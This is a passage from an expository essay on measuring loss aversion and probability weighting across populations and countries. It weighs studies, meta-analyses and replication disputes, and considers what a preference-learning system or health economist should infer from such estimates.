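Mrkva's team calculated λ by dividing the prize by the smallest loss that a person refused, so someone who accepted a loss of $25 and refused one of $50 got a λ of 2. The three later surveys contained no bet that loses money on average, so nobody could show much loss tolerance in them. With four possible losses there are five places to switch from yes to no, and the middle one gives a λ of 2, so people who switched at random would have produced the same median. The acceptance rates are better evidence of loss aversion than the median, because random switching would have led 20 per cent of people to accept even the $100 loss, five times as many as did.

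The limited range of bets doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ. About 5 per cent of people in the 2010 survey accepted an even chance of winning or losing $20, while 60 per cent of Chapman's sample accepted a bet with worse terms. The curvature of the value function can't explain the difference either, because it would affect a bet with equal stakes only if we assumed, for both studies, that it was very different for gains and losses.

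The tasks also differed in stakes and presentation. Chapman's participants chose for real money and saw each bet on its own, with a sure amount of zero as the alternative. Mrkva's respondents considered an imaginary investment and saw the equal-stakes bet near the end of a list of much better ones, which may have made it look like a bad deal. According to FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Zeif and Yechiam (2022) reproduced Mrkva's results with the original task. In five further studies totalling 2,001 people, they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order, and found no loss aversion for small amounts.

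In Mrkva's own data, λ also depended heavily on the task. In a separate study, 360 car buyers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland considered coin flips with a prize of €6, and about half accepted one with a possible loss of €5. Their λ averaged 1.12. The same people had an average λ between 1.8 and 2.7 when Mrkva's team compared the prices they would ask and pay for a model car, or for features such as a navigation system. A developer who used the coin flips to calibrate a correction for loss aversion would have made almost no change to the prices these buyers asked for goods.

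Mrkva and colleagues found lower loss aversion among younger and better educated people and infer that studies of students understate it, whereas Chapman's result implies that such studies overstate it. Chapman's comparison is the better test of whether students are representative of their compatriots, because the students and the public did the same task. Among the 138 college-educated people under 35 in the representative sample, 31 per cent were loss-tolerant, almost the same share as among the Pittsburgh students. This suggests that the students were typical of young graduates, and that young graduates differ from the American public as a whole.

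### Two estimates from one Dutch panel

Booij, van Praag and van de Kuilen (2010), in *A parametric analysis of prospect theory's functionals for the general population*, surveyed 1,935 members of an internet panel representative of the Dutch population. Respondents filled in missing amounts, such as the prize that would make a coin flip between that prize and €12 as attractive as a coin flip between €100 and €64. The estimated loss-aversion coefficient, λ, was 1.6. The panel also showed the usual pattern of probability weighting, so this anomaly is not confined to students.

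Participants could enter any number, and many contradicted themselves. Chapman and colleagues note that the Dutch data yielded estimates of loss aversion for fewer than 30 per cent of participants. Booij and colleagues gave extra weight to the kinds of people who had dropped out most often, and their estimates hardly changed. But weighting can only correct for characteristics that they had recorded. If people who struggle with such questions also treat losses differently from others of the same age and education, the loss aversion estimate of 1.6 applies only to people who could answer the questions consistently.

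von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström (2011), in *Heterogeneity in Risky Choice Behavior in a Broad Population*, studied 1,422 people from the same panel and used real money. Their model gave each person a λ and a separate tendency to choose at random, so that careless answers would not pass for preferences. The median λ was 2.38. However, as Chapman's team notes, it ranged from 0.12 to 4.47 depending on the assumed form of the model, and none of the 56 gambles lost money on average, so strong loss tolerance would have been hard to detect.

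The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.5 within one population, more than the factor of 1.3 that l'Haridon and Vieider's income equation predicts between the United States and a country with a tenth of its income. A developer who compared λ estimates from different studies in different countries could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between cultures.

Booij and colleagues cite an experiment on the same panel in which the general public gave about twice as many inconsistent answers as students normally do. A learner that estimated its rationality parameter β from students' choices would therefore treat the public's choices as stronger evidence of their preferences than they are.

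### Who is more loss-averse

The two American studies also differ on which people are most loss-averse. The table gives the difference in λ, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in each trait.

| Trait | Mrkva and colleagues | Chapman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.16 | −0.04 |
| Education | −0.17 | +0.10 |
| Income (log) | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Cognitive ability | not measured | +0.17 |

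Both studies adjusted each figure for other traits, but not for the same ones. In Chapman's column, the effects of age and income are too small to distinguish from zero, and the effect of education is borderline.

#### Wealth

It is unclear whether richer people have a higher or lower λ. Higher income was associated with slightly lower loss aversion in Mrkva's American surveys, but with higher loss aversion among the European car buyers (+0.23). In Chapman's sample, people with higher incomes were somewhat more loss-averse, but adjusting for education and cognitive ability removed much of this association.

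Mrkva's surveys included over 3,000 people with more than $1 million in net worth. Their median λ was also 2, and only 22 per cent of them would risk $50 for an even chance of $100, compared with 25 per cent of all respondents. Losing $50 would not leave a millionaire unable to pay the rent, so if people would really choose as they answered, most of these refusals cannot be explained by Maria's reason.

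Chapman and colleagues found that people who had recently lost a job, had a car accident or had trouble with their housing were slightly more loss-tolerant, as were people with few financial assets and people who gambled. If needs like Maria's were the main source of loss aversion, people in financial trouble should instead have a high λ. Perhaps people who worry less about possible losses end up suffering more of them, or people get used to losing. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations. Neither study rules out that some poor people refuse bets for Maria's reason, because the averages may also include others who take more risks than they can afford.

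#### Age

Age had the most consistent effect in Mrkva's data. Older people were more loss-averse in all four American surveys and on all three measures in the European study. Adjusting for 27 other characteristics, including retirement, income, savings and debts, did not shrink the effect, and it was slightly larger among millionaires. It also held when the researchers included people with inconsistent answers and tried different assumptions about probability weighting. Mrkva's team suggests that older people give more weight to whatever they think of first, which in a risky choice is usually the loss.

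Chapman's team, whose method allows for errors in each answer, found no such effect. With the ten-question version, older people were slightly less loss-averse. But they were more cautious about gambles with only gains, by 0.10 standard deviations after adjustment.

These findings can be reconciled because the studies treat general caution differently. A person who dislikes all gambles will refuse Mrkva's investments and get a high λ, whereas Chapman's questions about gains alone make it possible to attribute the same refusals to general caution. Adjusting for caution reduced Mrkva and colleagues' estimate of the effect of age only from 0.16 to 0.14, but they measured caution with a single question about where a household likes to put its savings. A preference learner has to attribute an older person's refusals to the right parameter, because a higher λ affects only trade-offs between gains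 and losses.

Age may also affect probability weighting. Booij and colleagues found that probability weighting for gains varied with age and gender, while weighting for losses was unrelated to any characteristic they tested.

#### Education and knowledge

Education has effects on λ of similar size but opposite sign in the two American studies. The Dutch survey is consistent with Mrkva's result, since less educated people there took fewer risks, mainly because their λ was higher. But in Mrkva's surveys the effect of education fell from −0.17 to −0.02 after adjustment for the 27 other characteristics, so schooling itself may explain little of the difference. A developer who adjusted λ for a user's education would have to guess whether to raise or lower it.

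Knowledge of the thing at stake had a larger effect. The European car buyers rated how much they knew about safety, comfort, fuel economy and navigation systems. Someone one standard deviation more knowledgeable about a feature was 0.42 standard deviations less loss-averse about that feature, but no less loss-averse about the others. General intelligence or skill with numbers could not produce this pattern, because the same person's loss aversion varied from feature to feature. Mrkva and colleagues suggest that people who know little about a feature have to work out its value on the spot, and think first about what they would lose. A learner that assigned each person a single λ would therefore miss differences between the same driver's choices about fuel and comfort.

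#### Numeracy

Neither study measured numeracy on its own. The nearest substitute is Chapman's test of cognitive ability, which has six puzzles with patterns and rotated shapes and three simple arithmetic problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. The score was the strongest predictor of λ that Chapman's team examined. People with higher scores were more loss-averse but less cautious about gambles with only gains (−0.29), so they were not closer to the standard theory in every respect.

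Random answers cannot fully account for this result. In bets that combined a gain with a loss, the lowest-scoring third of the public accepted 74 per cent of those that made money on average and 60 per cent of those that lost it. The highest-scoring third accepted 65 and 35 per cent. Noisier choices would produce a smaller gap, as seen in the low-scoring group, but someone who answered at random would accept only half of the losing bets, and this group accepted more. The comparison is a little rough, because the program offered different bets to different people. Chapman and colleagues also found that people who contradicted themselves were not responsible for the link with cognitive ability.

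The two groups therefore need different values of β as well as λ. The evidence from other studies is mixed. Chapman's team cites a large American study that also found more loss aversion among people with greater cognitive skill, and a Danish study that found no relationship.

The best evidence on probability weighting is still l'Haridon and Vieider's finding that students with better grades were slightly more sensitive to probability. None of these results concerns framing, so they provide no basis for adjusting a framing correction to a user's age, wealth or numeracy.

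### Richer people and richer countries

Economists usually expect people to take more risks as they become richer, because a given loss matters less to them. Many studies within countries have found this, but l'Haridon and Vieider found that students in richer countries took fewer risks than students in poorer ones. *Measuring risk preferences in rural Ethiopia* (Vieider, Beyene and colleagues, 2018) calls this combination a risk–income paradox. L'Haridon and Vieider used the rural survey from that paper to check their Ethiopian results.

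The team interviewed 504 heads of household in 36 highland villages. Thirty-eight per cent could not read, so interviewers laid banknotes on a table and used coloured ping-pong balls to show the odds. The farmers compared sure amounts with seven different chances of winning 40 birr, worth about $6 at local prices. Most lived on less than $2 a day, yet they took more risks than students in most Western countries. The experiment included no losses, so it provides no estimate of λ.

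This sample showed both halves of the paradox. The villagers were poor and risk-tolerant, but the better-off among them, judged by the size and altitude of their land, were more risk-tolerant than the rest. Because each farmer valued seven gambles, Vieider and colleagues could separate preferences from random error. Many earlier studies had concluded that poor farmers were very cautious, but some used lists of options that stopped at the choice a risk-neutral person would make, so any random answer counted as caution.

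Risk tolerance does not always rise with income within a country. Vieider's team cites studies in rural Thailand and Vietnam in which it did, but also an experiment in six Latin American countries that found no relationship and a Danish study in which risk tolerance fell as income rose. In the Netherlands, von Gaudecker's team found the link only for gambles that combined gains with losses.

Within countries, people with higher household incomes take more risks. If the same were true between countries, Ethiopians would be more cautious than Germans, but they take more risks. Some other difference between the countries must outweigh the effect of household income.

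A developer who had only national averages could easily misjudge individuals. Suppose average monthly income is €400 in one country and €4,000 in another, and the average person values a 50% chance of winning €20 at €11 in the poorer country and €9 in the richer one. The developer concludes from these two points that a tenfold rise in income lowers the value by €2, and applies this formula to each user's own income. The numbers in the table are invented.

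| Person | Monthly income | True value | National average | Formula applied to own income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor country, poorer person | €200 | €10.50 | €11.00 | €11.60 |
| Poor country, richer person | €600 | €11.50 | €11.00 | €10.65 |
| Rich country, poorer person | €2,000 | €8.50 | €9.00 | €9.60 |
| Rich country, richer person | €6,000 | €9.50 | €9.00 | €8.65 |

In both countries, the richer person values the gamble at €0.50 above the national average, but the formula puts the value €0.35 below it. The formula also adjusts the poorer person's value in the wrong direction. The errors are €0.85 for the richer person and €1.10 for the poorer, roughly twice what they would be if the developer had used the national average for everyone. Data from more countries would not reveal the problem, because the formula fits the national averages perfectly.

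The same danger exists for λ. L'Haridon and Vieider's equation gives poorer countries a higher λ, so applying it to individuals would assign a higher λ to poorer Americans. Mrkva's surveys provide weak evidence for that adjustment, and Chapman's provide weak evidence for the opposite one.

Even the national pattern may depend on whose choices researchers study. In *Loss Aversion around the World*, Xie, Hwang and Pantelous inferred λ from how pension funds in 31 mostly rich countries divided their money between shares, bonds and other assets. They found that λ rose with national income. But trustees and regulators make those decisions, so this is weak evidence about how ordinary people in those countries treat losses.

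### How much the traits explain together

In Mrkva's four American surveys, age, education, financial experience and self-rated skill as an investor together explained between 2 and 9 per cent of the variance in λ. Chapman's coefficients imply about 6 per cent for cognitive ability, income, education, gender, age and marriage combined, calculated by multiplying each trait's adjusted effect by its simple correlation with λ and adding the results. Von Gaudecker and colleagues found that such traits were related to people's choices, but that a model also had to allow for differences between people that the traits do not capture.

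At the top of this range, adjusting λ for all the traits would still leave a developer with about 95 per cent of the original standard deviation across users. Part of that spread is measurement error, which no trait could predict. When Chapman and colleagues measured the same people twice, about six months apart, the two estimates of λ correlated at 0.38. If all the change between measurements was error, the six traits would explain about a sixth of the stable differences between people.

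People's answers to ten questions about coin flips predicted 14 per cent of the variance in their λ half a year later (a correlation of 0.38), more than twice as much as the six traits did.

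## Whether the differences reflect tastes, errors or the test itself

The two Dutch estimates of λ showed that a difference in method can be mistaken for a difference between cultures. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, help measure how much the method matters.

### Loss aversion in 150 articles

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Few features of the studies were strongly associated with the size of λ.

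*Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), the working paper behind the article, lists the effect of each feature. λ was 0.16 higher in samples of the general public than in university students, and 0.40 higher in farmers, but both intervals include zero. Compared with European studies, λ was 0.04 lower in North America, 0.05 lower in Asia and 0.19 lower in Africa, and these intervals also include zero. The interval for Oceania, where λ was 0.40 lower, excludes zero, but only 7 of the 185 samples came from there.

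The African figure is hard to reconcile with l'Haridon and Vieider's finding that λ is higher in poorer countries. Their comparison is stronger evidence because students in every country did the same task. The African figure comes from eight samples, and some of the African studies recruited farmers, so the effects of place and occupation are hard to separate. For the same reason, the figure for the general public is weak evidence against Chapman and colleagues, who gave students and the public the same questions and found the public less loss-averse.

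Even the choice of summary statistic can create an apparent cultural difference. In 85 cases, researchers reported both the mean and the median λ of the same participants. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, a gap that arises because a few people with a very high λ pull the mean up. A developer who compared one country's mean with another's median could find a twofold difference between identical populations.

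Together, all the recorded features explained 14.4 per cent of the variance between estimates. The average λ varied from paper to paper, with a standard deviation of about 0.74. Under the log-normal curve that Brown and colleagues fitted, about 30 per cent of papers would have an average λ below 1.5, where correcting with 2.25 does more harm than not correcting. Using 1.955 instead lowers the threshold to 1.40 and the share of papers below it to about 23 per cent.

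### A change of method against a change of continent

Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, did the same for the other parameters of prospect theory, using 812 estimates from 166 papers, which covered 52,000 people in 69 countries. Likelihood sensitivity γ averaged 0.68. They estimated a 99.2 per cent probability that a future study would find γ below 1, so the anomaly almost certainly exists.

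Its size depended more on the elicitation method than on any other recorded feature. Some researchers show people one pair of options at a time, while others use a choice list, like l'Haridon and Vieider's lists of sure amounts. The table compares the effect of using a choice list with the effects of place and population. Higher elevation here means less caution about gains, whereas a higher δ in l'Haridon and Vieider's work means more.

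| Change in the study | Sensitivity γ (95% interval) | Elevation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice list instead of single choices | −0.17 (−0.22 to −0.13) | +0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |
| Hypothetical instead of real money | −0.11 (−0.16 to −0.07) | −0.07 (−0.16 to 0.03) |
| General public instead of students | −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.04) | +0.18 (0.01 to 0.34) |
| North America instead of Europe | +0.09 (0.04 to 0.14) | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.16) |
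| Asia instead of Europe | −0.03 (−0.08 to 0.02) | +0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) |
| Africa instead of Europe | −0.09 (−0.19 to 0.02) | +0.32 (0.13 to 0.51) |

The choice of method affects measured sensitivity about twice as much as the difference between Europe and North America does. Suppose one team uses single choices in Boston and another uses lists in Berlin. Boston's measured sensitivity should be 0.26 higher, with about two thirds of that gap coming from the method. If the teams swap methods, Berlin will appear more sensitive than Boston by 0.08.

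By contrast, no elicitation method had a clear effect on elevation, but African samples were noticeably less cautious about gains, though they supplied only 26 of the 812 estimates. This result agrees with l'Haridon and Vieider's findings for poorer countries, but the meta-analysis includes their study, so the agreement is not independent.

These are correlations between studies that differ in many ways, and Imai and colleagues warn against treating them as causal. They cite an experiment by Ranoua Bouchouicha and colleagues that presented identical choices in both formats and supports a causal effect on sensitivity. All the recorded features together explained only 21.5 per cent of the variation in sensitivity and 20.9 per cent of the variation in elevation. Elicitation method was the best predictor of sensitivity, but it explained only 8 per cent of the total variation, about a third of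 the explained part. Most of the variation between studies therefore has no known source, so a developer who attributes it to culture is guessing.

### Stakes, translation and unfamiliar questions

L'Haridon and Vieider used the same method everywhere, which removes one source of false differences. Others remain because the same task can mean different things to different people.

If people everywhere become more cautious as the stakes rise, an experimenter who offers $20 in both Boston and Addis Ababa will find more caution in Addis Ababa, where the money buys more. Converting the prizes at purchasing power parity, as l'Haridon and Vieider did, equalises what they buy but not their share of people's income. Average income in their data was 43 times higher in the United States than in Ethiopia, so the converted prize was 43 times larger relative to average income in Ethiopia. This difference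 cannot explain why Ethiopian students took more risks with gains, since larger stakes should have made them more careful, but it might explain part of their higher λ. Researchers can check by running the task at several stakes in every country and comparing countries both at equal purchasing power and at equal shares of income.

Hypothetical money makes large stakes affordable, but the table suggests that using it lowers measured sensitivity by more than the gap between Europe and North America. Brown and colleagues, however, found no clear difference in λ between real and hypothetical money.

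Translation can change the anomaly. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" might mean exactly 200 or at least 200. The psychologist David Mandel reported in 2014 that most people read it as "at least", and that the framing effect vanished when the text made clear that the number was exact. Other psychologists have since found that the effect survives such clarifications, so his explanation remains in dispute. If Mandel is right, a translator who picks a phrase closer to "exactly" will shrink the effect in that language, and researchers will report a national difference that the wording caused.

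Answering in a second language may also affect the results. Boaz Keysar and colleagues found in 2012 that the framing effect disappeared when people answered the disease problem in a foreign language. A study conducted in English among people who speak another language at home could therefore understate the effect. Researchers usually guard against poor translation with back-translation, in which a second translator who has not seen the original translates the text back into the source language. This catches wrong words more reliably than wrong implications, so it helps to ask some participants how they understood the question.

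Percentages and choice lists are also more familiar to some people than to others. Vieider and colleagues addressed this problem in rural Ethiopia by using banknotes and ping-pong balls. Practice rounds help too, as do questions with an obviously correct answer, such as a choice between €10 and €12. Repeating a few questions shows how consistently each population answers. Excluding everyone who fails these checks is risky because the people who remain may represent their country less well, especially where the task is least familiar.

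### Noise that looks like a preference

Careless or confused answers can shift the average valuation of a gamble. For example, a list might ask people to choose between a 10 per cent chance of $25 and sure amounts from $0 to $25. Suppose everyone in two countries values gambles at their average return, but one person in five in the first country and two in five in the second mark a row at random. Random answers average $12.50. The gamble is worth $2.50, but the average valuation is $4.50 in the first country and $6.50 in the second. For a 90 per cent chance, worth $22.50, the averages are $20.50 and $18.50.

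Both countries now appear to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. Imai and colleagues use this weighting curve as their baseline:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With δ set to 1, the averages imply a γ of 0.69 in the first country and 0.48 in the second, even though nobody in either country misjudges a probability. The first value almost equals the meta-analytic average, and the gap between the two is larger than any difference between continents in the table.

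The medians would show what had happened, since they stay at $2.50 and $22.50. An ordinary error term in the statistical model helps less, because it usually treats errors in both directions as equally likely. But someone who values a gamble at $22.50 on a list that stops at $25 has much more room to err downwards than upwards.

Noise can also create a false difference in caution. Suppose a gamble is worth €10 on average. If the sure amounts on a list run from €2 to €12, random answers average €7 and look cautious. If they run from €8 to €18, random answers average €13 and look adventurous. Ola Andersson and colleagues used lists with opposite slants like these in a 2016 study of the Danish public. People with lower cognitive ability looked more risk-averse than others on one kind of list and less risk-averse on the other. Two countries that differ only in how many people answer carelessly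 would show the same false difference. Researchers can detect it by using both kinds of list in each country, because a real difference in caution keeps the same direction on both.

Even people who answer carefully may show an anomaly because the question is hard. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people how sure they were about their own valuations. Those who were less sure responded less to changes in probability. Enke and Graeber attribute this to people leaning towards an intermediate answer when they find a gamble hard to value. Someone who moves every valuation a fifth of the way towards $12.50 reports $4.50 and $20.50, which match the first country's averages. We therefore can't tell from the averages whether everyone does this or a fifth of people answer at random.

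L'Haridon and Vieider found lower sensitivity and larger random errors in poorer countries, as one would expect if students there found the task harder. But the students could also have differed in how they weigh probabilities. The distinction matters because difficulty depends on the task. A fruit seller in Addis Ababa who hesitates over a printed list may judge the risk of spoiled stock very well. If a learner estimated her γ from the list and applied it to her orders, it would correct a mistake she doesn't make at work.

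### Lotteries without risk

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tried to separate the difficulty of valuing a gamble from its risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 that each contained $25 and 10 that were empty. In the lottery version, they received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" version, they received the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is $22.50. The mirror involves no risk, so risk preferences can't explain why someone would value it at any other amount.

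Oprea built mirrors for loss aversion in the same way. Half the boxes contained a $10 loss and half a gain, and participants said how large the gain had to be for them to prefer the boxes to nothing. With a gain of $14, the mirror pays $2 for certain, so anyone who refuses it gives up $2.

Among the 184 people in the main experiment, the pattern usually attributed to probability weighting was 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80 per cent as strong. People who showed the anomalies in one version tended to show them in the other (correlation 0.62). Only 14 per cent showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors. Making the arithmetic easier changed little. Oprea concluded that the anomalies are largely mistakes, which people make because working out the value of such a set takes effort. He also concluded that the anomalies reveal little about tastes for risk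 or loss.

Oprea found that replacing the choice lists with a task in which people stated a price changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. In another version, where 113 students played for five times the money, loss aversion in the riskless mirrors was only 54 per cent as strong as in lotteries, so a real dislike of losses may explain more of the loss aversion in lotteries.

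Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and blamed a confusing design. The match between lotteries and mirrors came from the three quarters of participants who made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. They also preferred clearly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, most of those who made no mistakes valued the mirrors correctly and still valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, which summarises a separate paper on testing elicitation methods, reports that 55 per cent of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 less than 10 such boxes.

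Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among the same careful participants, the mean valuations of mirrors still show the pattern. Oprea adds in *Reply to Data Colada* that the errors are strongly skewed in the direction prospect theory predicts instead of scattering evenly. But random answers on a bounded list are skewed the same way, as the example of the two countries shows, so the skew cannot show that people treat lotteries and mirrors alike for the same reason.

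Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, provide better evidence about what remains once people understand the task. In several experiments, more than 4,000 participants faced risky choices and risk-free counterparts. When the safer option involved no risk, 76 per cent chose it in the risky tasks, and 64 per cent chose its counterpart in the risk-free ones. Always picking the option worth more would have produced 50 per cent in both. This resembles Oprea's result, but when the researchers stressed that the counterparts involved no risk, or counted only the tasks that people had understood, the pattern shrank sharply in the risk-free tasks and stayed strong in the risky ones. Much of people's caution about small gambles therefore seems to be a response to risk. The experiments did not cover loss aversion or framing.

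Bernheim and colleagues also tested whether low confidence identifies mistakes. When choosing between a safe option and a gamble, participants took the safe option in 43 per cent of the choices they felt unsure about and 78 per cent of the others. If low confidence marked errors, these figures would imply that taking the risk was the error and caution the considered choice, the opposite of what the mirrors suggest. In a follow-up with 600 people, many said they were unsure only because the gamble might turn out badly or because they liked both options about equally. A learner should therefore not discount a choice merely because the person felt unsure.

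In comparisons between countries, mirrors may be more useful for checking the test than for explaining choices under risk. If two populations differ as much on mirrors as on lotteries, the difference probably comes from how they handle the task. If they differ only on lotteries, it more likely reflects their attitudes to risk.

### What a learner should do with a real difference

Suppose the difference between Elena and Jonas remains after all these checks. Her λ is 1.2, his is 2.25, and each asks for €20 to give up half an hour. What the learner should infer still depends on what loss aversion is.

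If an anomaly is an error, the learner should correct for it. Framing effects are the strongest case for treating anomalies as errors, since few people would say on reflection that a programme's merits depend on whether officials describe its results as lives saved or as deaths. Oprea makes a similar argument about loss aversion and probability weighting, and concludes that policy should not accommodate them. There is also direct evidence that people reject some of their own choices. In a 2022 experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, participants first said which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow. When their later choices between lotteries broke those rules, many changed the choices.

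On this view, the populations need different corrections, but the goal is the same. The learner divides each price by the local λ and values Elena's half hour at €16.67 and Jonas's at €8.89. Health economists have proposed corrections of this kind for people's answers about the value of health. The learner could instead set aside the choices that people misunderstood and learn from the rest, which Bernheim and colleagues call the welfare-relevant domain. But checks of understanding missed a quarter of the objective mistakes in their risk-free tasks. With such checks, the learner would also discard more answers from a population that was less used to these questions, which would leave it with less information about the people it already understood worst.

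A second view is that anomalies partly reflect real concerns, such as Maria's rent. The feeling of loss is another, since a person who will be miserable for a week after losing €100 has a reason to avoid losing it. Even framing effects may be partly reasonable. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have argued that speakers tend to choose a description for a reason, so a doctor who talks about survival may be hinting that the outlook is good. A patient who responds to the wording is then responding to information, and the strength of the hint may differ between languages.

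Let κ be the weight on losses that a person would endorse after thinking it over, somewhere between 1 and λ. Then:

value of the half hour = asking price × (κ ÷ λ)

If Elena would endorse no extra weight on losses and Jonas would endorse a weight of 1.8, her half hour is worth €16.67 and his is worth €16.00, so the large gap implied by the first view almost disappears. If each would endorse their full λ, both half hours are worth €20. Choices reveal λ but not κ, so a learner based on this view also needs evidence about why people avoid losses, such as their answers when asked what they would do if they lost the money and whether relatives could help. Without that evidence, it can only place Elena's value between €16.67 and €20 and Jonas's between €8.89 and €20. These ranges overlap, so the learner should not yet conclude that her time is worth more than his.

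The weakness of this view is that researchers can defend almost any anomaly by inventing a concern behind it. A proposed concern should therefore imply a testable prediction that an error would not. If Jonas fears losses because he has no savings, his λ should fall when he acquires some. Mrkva and colleagues found that millionaires were still cautious about losses, which suggests that such predictions can fail.

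Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden reject the assumption that there is a hidden value to recover. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), they argue that behavioural economists picture each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to work out what that agent would choose. But psychology does not explain how this agent would come to have consistent preferences, and good reasoning does not guarantee them. Someone in a cafeteria may take cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They may know everything relevant about both and reason correctly, but simply want whichever they see first. Asking which choice is the error assumes a fixed preference that the person may not have.

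If they are right, neither €16.67 nor €8.89 is Elena's or Jonas's true value. The learner should record what people choose in each situation and predict from that, without converting the answers into a single underlying number. When two populations differ, it should treat the difference as a fact about their choices and correct neither towards the other. Sugden proposes that economic policy give people more opportunities to choose for themselves, and an assistant could do the same by offering Elena the delivery at its price instead of deciding for her.

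This advice is hard to follow when the learner must act without asking or choose the wording of its own question. It also fits some anomalies badly. A person who wants money and refuses a guaranteed $2 has made a mistake, whatever one thinks of inner agents. The dispute may therefore have different answers for different anomalies. The case for correction is strongest when a person loses something they want and gets nothing in return, and weakest when the only evidence of error is a λ above 1.

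### Whose standard defines an error

Each of these views depends on what a person would endorse on reflection, and people may reflect by different standards. *Folk standards of sound judgment* (Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues, 2020) found that ordinary people distinguish being rational from being reasonable. American participants described rational people as logical, analytical and unemotional, and reasonable people as fair, honest and kind. They expected a rational person to search for the best option and a reasonable person to settle for an acceptable one. A similar contrast appeared in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Russian texts.

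The researchers then used the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. Participants expected a reasonable person to give more than a rational one. Their own choices usually fell in between, so behaviour that looks irrational may be an attempt to be reasonable.

To see whether this held outside North America, Grossmann and colleagues repeated the test with about 600 people in Pakistan, including bankers, street merchants and people from rural areas where most people barter. Overall, participants also expected a reasonable person to give more than a rational one. The difference was clear among the merchants and the barterers, but smaller and not statistically significant among the bankers. More educated participants distinguished less between the two standards.

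Most people who build learning systems are highly educated, so their idea of a mistake may be closer to the bankers' than to the barterers'. Hiring a developer in Karachi would not necessarily solve this problem, because the two groups differed within Pakistani society. Asking only educated users which of their choices they regret would also miss this difference.

In Grossmann and colleagues' North American experiments, participants tended to prefer a rational agent to act for themselves and a reasonable one to act for the other party, so it is not safe to conclude that people want their own assistants to be reasonable. The Pakistani study did not include this question. If this preference is widespread, users will give a different standard when asked about their own assistant than when asked about other people's.

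These experiments concern sharing and cooperation and do not show that people consider loss aversion or framing effects reasonable. A risky choice could still meet one standard and fail the other when one person's loss falls on others. If Jonas turns down a good bet because his parents would have to cover the loss, a learner that treats his refusal as an error will discount his concern for his parents.

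## Bias models in current use and how well they transfer

By 2001, health economists were correcting choices for loss aversion and probability weighting, using parameter values that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated from 25 Californian students. Machine-learning researchers have since used parts of prospect theory to train language models, again with the same parameter values for everyone. Researchers who test how well choice models transfer to new groups of people have nearly always tested how well the models predict choices, which is easier than inferring what people value.

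### Health values from students' gambles

To compare treatments, a health service needs a value for life with a given condition, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. Researchers can get one by describing an operation that would either cure the patient or kill them, and asking for the lowest chance of a cure at which the patient would accept it. Suppose Ruth, who has chronic back pain, answers 90 per cent. Under the standard theory of choice, her life with back pain has a value of 0.90.

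Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed a correction for answers like Ruth's. If she judges both outcomes against her present state, a cure is a gain and death is a loss. Let u be the value of her present state. A cure adds 1 − u and death takes away u, so at the point where she can't decide:

w⁺(0.9) · (1 − u) = λ · w⁻(0.1) · u

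u = w⁺(0.9) / (w⁺(0.9) + λ · w⁻(0.1))

With the students' median parameters, the two weights are 0.71 and 0.17 and λ is 2.25, which gives u = 0.65. The correction more than triples the benefit of curing her, from 0.10 to 0.35 per year of life. The table shows how much of this depends on λ when the weights stay at the students' values.

| Correction | Value of life with back pain | Healthy years gained from a cure that lasts ten years |
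|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| Probability weighting only (λ = 1) | 0.81 | 1.9 |
| λ = 1.6 | 0.72 | 2.8 |
| λ = 2.25 | 0.65 | 3.5 |

If the health service pays up to €20,000 for each healthy year, it should buy a €60,000 cure when the loss-aversion coefficient λ is 2.25 but refuse it when λ is 1.6, the value Booij and colleagues found in the Dutch population.

Bleichrodt and colleagues wanted to resolve a contradiction between two methods of asking people how much they value an outcome. In the second method, the person hears the odds of a gamble and names the certain outcome that would be equally good. The two methods should agree under the standard theory, but in practice they don't. For someone with the students' parameters and a true value of 0.65, the first method would give a value of 0.90 and the second about 0.85, if the person sees every outcome of the second gamble as a gain.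 In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy. They recommended using corrected values when researchers cannot work through the biases with people directly.

The agreement is evidence for the correction, because the two answers could differ under another λ. With λ at 1.6, for example, the first would become 0.72 and the second would stay at 0.65. But agreement across a group doesn't show that the correction is right for Ruth. The economists Glenn Harrison and Don Ross objected in 2017 to the general practice of using median parameters. One reason for doubt is that there may be nobody who is close to the median on every parameter. Another is that the students were gambling over money, while Ruth is thinking about the risk of dying in surgery.

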